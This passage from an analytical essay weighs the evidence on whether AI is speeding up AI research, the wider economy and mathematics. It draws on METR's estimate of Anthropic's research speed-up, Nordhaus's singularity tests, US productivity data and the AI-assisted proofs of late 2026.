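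The second reason is enough to reconcile the figures. If AI makes 41% of a project's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1.6 times as fast, which happens to be AI's multiplier in the main calculation above.

In April 2026, when Anthropic was citing a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter definition. By that definition, AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. A twelvefold gain would be extraordinary under this definition, and employees answering a quick poll were probably using a looser one.

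The amount of code people write is easier to measure than their productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, which also depends on choosing questions and interpreting results. Under these models, coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. As a simple illustration, if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output.

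Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise is effectively fourfold, and output in the same illustration grows only 1.6 times. Kwa says the argument is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys earlier in the year, when the company cited one as evidence that its AI was not yet dangerous. In a review of a February risk report, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied on other evidence. Such surveys are weak evidence whatever conclusion they support, so the same caution applies to the twelvefold figure.

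### Anthropic's own statements

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The company reported that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so Claude was partly rating its own contribution.

Even an accurate index of this kind measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly leads tasks that weren't holding up research.

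Zvi reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The result depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% in six months reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% by February 2027. If the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the first 26%, both curves rise too fast.

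Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up were at first clearly below two. The document for its Opus 5.5 model in September gave a figure of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7. The rise from these figures to METR's 1.9 could be noise rather than a growing acceleration, because "at least 1.5" is a lower limit and all three figures lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's tone changed in the first week of November. In the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy, which is two years of AI progress in one year. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is measured against the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the speedup must be plausibly due to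 AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version of the report. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of METR's "around twice", but the central estimate is 1.9, slightly below double, and the interval starts at 1.5. The conclusion also depends on which earlier rate counts as the fastest sustained one. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, doubling that rate is a lower bar than the policy intends.

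In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration then occurring. So Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to advertise fast progress, seems in this case to have understated it.

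McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

### What AI agents can do without people

A loop with little or no human work would need AI that can do research by itself. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. A person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

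Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems are much less capable in practice than famous charts suggest. On real work inside the two companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

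Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

His figures are good evidence against the view that AI could soon run a laboratory alone, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because an unreliable assistant can still save time if its work is easy to check. Suppose AI succeeds on 30% of tasks that would take a researcher eight hours, and checking each attempt takes one hour. A researcher who checks every attempt and does the failed 70% by hand would average 6.6 hours per task instead of eight, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

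Checking is harder when the task is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, the result shows why automating the engineering may leave much of the research undone.

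METR heard similar accounts in its interviews at Anthropic. According to KSL, AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

### One doubling, two futures

Zvi reads METR's report as a sign that recursive self-improvement may be close. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away and that there is no clear bottleneck, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. Cotra likewise says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Over roughly the same months, Naam sees slow growth in the work AI can do reliably.

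The two sides disagree more about what comes next than about the present. The doubling may be a one-time increase, after which progress continues at the new pace, or the start of a feedback loop that keeps increasing the pace. The table shows three hypothetical futures, with the rate of progress before October 2025 set to 1.

| Twelve months from | Fading | Single step | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
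| October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| October 2026 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| October 2027 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

All three begin with METR's reading. Fitting one straight line to the whole first year also hides how the pace changed within it. If the pace had jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the year would have brought as much progress as 1.9 years at the old rate. A steady climb from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate would have produced the same total. After six months the two paths would have differed by less than a quarter of a year's progress at the old rate, which is hard to detect with a noisy index.

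The compute-bottleneck formula has the same difficulty. If ρ is −1, an AI multiplier of 1.6 means that AI has in effect made the research workforce four times as large, and the multiplier can never exceed 2, so most of the gain has already happened. If ρ is −0.2, the same multiplier means that AI has in effect made the workforce 2.7 times as large, and the multiplier could in principle reach 32. Measuring today's speed more precisely would not tell us which value of ρ is right.

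A second measurement of the same kind, after another year of data, might distinguish compounding from a single step. If the pace after October 2026 is 3.6 times the old rate and the error is proportionally as large as METR's, the new interval would run from about 2.8 to 5.3. Its lower end would be barely above the top of the present interval. Slower compounding, like the loop with r = 1.2, would take longer to detect.

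The record also has to include spending on staff and experiments, which could raise the pace too. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if the pace kept rising while that spending grew no faster than before. Anthropic could also estimate r directly by comparing gains in software efficiency with the total research effort of its staff and AI agents. METR saw records of both efficiency and spending on agents, but neither is public.

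The automation index would provide another test if independent reviewers rated the work. If Claude's share rose from 26% to 90% while the pace of progress stayed at 1.9, that would suggest that experiments or some other scarce input were limiting the research, and that adding more AI researchers would not start runaway progress. If the pace rose along with Claude's share, and other companies showed the same pattern, the case for reading 3 would be much stronger.

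## Whether the speed-up shows in the economy and in science

A company can double the pace at which it improves its AI models without changing anything outside the company. Reading 4 of the claim that the singularity has begun would require the whole economy to leave its past growth path. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's threshold requires, so economists look for signs that would appear earlier.

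### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known set of early signs comes from William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In its growth model, the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace workers and other conventional inputs.

The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift from workers to machines as machines become relatively cheaper. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by using 1.25% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. When it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines as these get cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy also makes up more of the total. When it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the slow-improving inputs hold back growth.

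Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, better technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

A simplified version shows why. If the amount of machinery also stays fixed, output grows by 10% times capital's share of income. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share changes each year by

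10% × (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. That is a rise of 2% a year if σ is 1.25 and a fall of 2.5% if σ is 0.8. The table starts with a capital share of 30% and compounds continuously.

| Years from the start | Capital's share, σ = 1.25 | Output growth | Capital's share, σ = 0.8 | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 54% | 5.4% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 76% | 7.6% | 3% | 0.3% |

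Growth can't exceed 10% in this model, but that limit disappears if firms use some of their extra output to buy more machines. With σ at 1.25, growth at first rises by only about 0.04 percentage points a year, too little to detect in a few years of data, so Nordhaus looked at several variables.

| Variable | If a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
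| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slightly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, summarises Nordhaus's tests of six variables. Four were moving away from a singularity, and the other two were moving towards one so slowly that he did not expect it before 2100. His data end before the present AI boom, so the results may have changed.

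### The latest American figures

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. One strong quarter doesn't establish a boom, because quarterly figures swing widely and are often revised. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) gave 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

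Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, so the two quarters around the turn of the year must have averaged only about 1.4%. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report on the same release, gives revised figures for productivity growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Productivity growth has fallen during two years in which AI improved very quickly. Output rose by 2.3% in the latest year, a rate at which it doubles in about thirty years.

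A longer comparison gives a more favourable result on Nordhaus's first test. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, so growth has risen since the slow years that Gordon described. But 2.2% is close to the American average since 1947, and the faster period began three years before ChatGPT launched.

Capital's share of output is the test that most favours a singularity. Labour's share fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47% for profits and other income from capital. Labour's share was a little above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and much of the fall came in the 2000s, long before people used language models at work. Large firms' growing power over prices may explain part of the fall. If labour's share has lost ten points in 25 years, it would take another 130 years to reach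 zero at the same pace.

Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, less than productivity, so wages fail the test. In Nordhaus's model, wages rise because workers have better machines. But if AI replaced workers outright, their pay could stagnate even during runaway growth, so slow wage growth doesn't rule out a singularity.

The evidence on information capital is mixed. Companies are buying AI chips and building data centres very quickly, which should increase information capital's share of all capital. But all capital includes every factory, warehouse and lorry, so the share can't change fast. The rise in chip rental prices that Todd noted counts against a singularity on the price test, but a shortage could explain it, since demand for chips can grow faster than factories can increase supply.

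All six variables describe the economy as a whole, so the tests provide little evidence for or against reading 3. An AI company could speed up its own research for a year or two before any of these variables changed.

### From using AI to earning money with it

Surveys of companies can show where AI's effect is lost before it reaches the productivity figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The Bureau broadened the wording of its question in late 2025 and the reported share jumped, but both of these figures come from the same wording. If the share kept rising at this pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. However, the question is yes-or-no, so it can't distinguish a firm where one person drafts letters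 with a chatbot from a firm that has handed most of its work to AI agents.

The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. These figures rely on managers' own reports, and the effect could have grown at companies that already had one without changing the share.

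The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The first two figures are compatible if writing code makes up about 36% of the work behind a release and AI leaves the rest unchanged, because doing that share 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.3. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap between coding and releases is probably smaller. The extra releases add little to the economy if nobody downloads them.

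The AI companies' sales have grown much faster than their customers' reported profits. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures come from unnamed sources and are unaudited. They also project recent sales over a full year, so they would overstate annual revenue if sales fell.

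The two figures total about $135 billion, or roughly 0.4% of American output, although many of the customers are abroad. If this revenue tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of the present American economy. Such growth would be hard to miss, but expecting it means assuming that a trend will continue, as in premise 4 of the lifetime argument. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers gain, since a firm that pays $100 for AI and saves $100 in wages is no better off.

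### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

A change is much easier to see in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. Some of these results have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that, under the equations describing how fluids flow, a smooth flow can develop a mathematical singularity within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling this question. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. By OpenAI's account, they took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

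Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a small program, the kernel, can check each step against basic axioms. The proof passed this check. But the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think any person had completely verified the 166-page paper. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, also dispute the credit, alleging that OpenAI used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the proof is still valid but is weaker evidence of what AI can discover without people.

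On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

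Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says there are thousands, but without the list nobody can calculate a success rate. The model solved about one problem in nine if it failed on 3,000, and about one in 25 if it failed on 9,000. To show whether AI is getting better at research mathematics, and how fast, we would need the success rates of successive models on the same set of problems.

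The most important of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Under the full hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Under the weaker version, the other zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts who worked through the proof found that it combined familiar ideas in a surprising way and introduced no new concepts.

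On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had improved a related result while trying. At the time, the company did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

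Within a day, independent experts had examined the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
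3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs such checks, which anyone can repeat. Sutherland ran them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts come from the checkers. According to the log, Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

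The Riemann hypothesis has therefore almost certainly been proved. An error would have to escape every checker, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Institute's rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. The institute's president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports.

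Nobody yet understands the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. They are right about understanding but go too far in calling the result empty. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption, even if nobody can follow the 17 million lines.

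How fast mathematics seems to be advancing depends on what is counted. The number of famous problems solved per month has risen enormously, but the number of ideas that mathematicians can explain to one another and reuse has risen much less, because people still have to understand the proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of OpenAI's papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Similarly, AI multiplied the amount of code but raised the number of finished software products much less.

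### Why mathematics may move before other fields

A proof checker is fast, cheap and almost always right. One that Sutherland used checked the entire Riemann proof in just over three minutes, on a computer running 64 processes at once. An AI system can therefore make many bad attempts and keep the rare good one. Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. At four minutes per check, a single computer can test a hundred attempts in under seven hours. If each test were a six-month experiment on mice, a hundred tests would take one laboratory fifty years, or a hundred laboratories six months.

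Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning because its results are easy to check. Programming shares this advantage to some extent, because a computer can test a program, though the tests may not capture what users want. Medicine, materials science and economics depend on measurements of the physical or social world, which AI can plan better but can't always speed up.

Even in mathematics, people have to do some of the checking. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to confirm that the statement means what readers think it means. Specialists had done this work for the Riemann hypothesis years earlier, but they may have to start from nothing for hundreds of less famous problems.

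The autumn's results are strong evidence that AI can now do original work of the highest difficulty in one field, but much weaker evidence that science in general has sped up. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding. It could also carry over further, since parts of AI research also consist of mathematical problems with measurable answers. Success rates in fields with slower and messier tests could show which is true, while counts of theorems can't.

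### Slow adoption or a delayed surge

There are two main explanations of why such capable AI has had so little effect on the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. In their view, adoption limits how fast AI changes the economy, because firms have to change their routines and satisfy regulators, and systems used in hospitals or power stations have to be reliable. They therefore expect the transformation to take decades, however fast the models improve.

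In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity rises by about 0.1% to 0.9% in total. That effect would be too small to distinguish from the quarterly swings in productivity.

The second explanation, which Brynjolfsson favours, is that a surge will come once companies have reorganised. It relies on *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David's account of the delay in electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, often in a building several storeys high. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which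 saved little.

The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and switch off those they weren't using. But this required new factories, and it made no sense to abandon old ones that were still profitable. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and more than half by about 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of these motors.

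On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who kept the shafts and belts. We would then expect the small effect seen in 2026 whether a surge was close or far off.

David's history doesn't clearly favour the second explanation, because Narayanan and Kapoor use it too, as an example of how long adoption takes. The two sides disagree about whether AI will shorten the delay. It might, because it runs on computers that firms already own and, unlike an electric motor, may help to redesign the work it takes over. But if the delay comes mostly from laws, liability and the need to earn trust, more capable AI will do less to reduce it.

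Both explanations fit the figures for 2026, so only later data can show which is right. Productivity growth above 4% a year for three or four years, while most firms had still not reorganised their work, would be strong evidence against the view that adoption determines how fast AI affects the economy. So would rapid gains in heavily regulated industries, where adoption should be slowest. One strong quarter would not be enough, nor would further mathematical proofs, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow for fast progress in AI methods.

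The prediction of a late surge is harder to refute, because its supporters can always ask for more time. To make it testable, they have to say what should trigger the surge. If the trigger is reorganisation, as it was with electric motors, firms that have rebuilt their work around AI should become more productive than similar firms that have only bought the tools. If they don't, or if half of all firms have reorganised by 2031 and productivity still grows by about 2% a year in 2041, the comparison with electricity will have failed.
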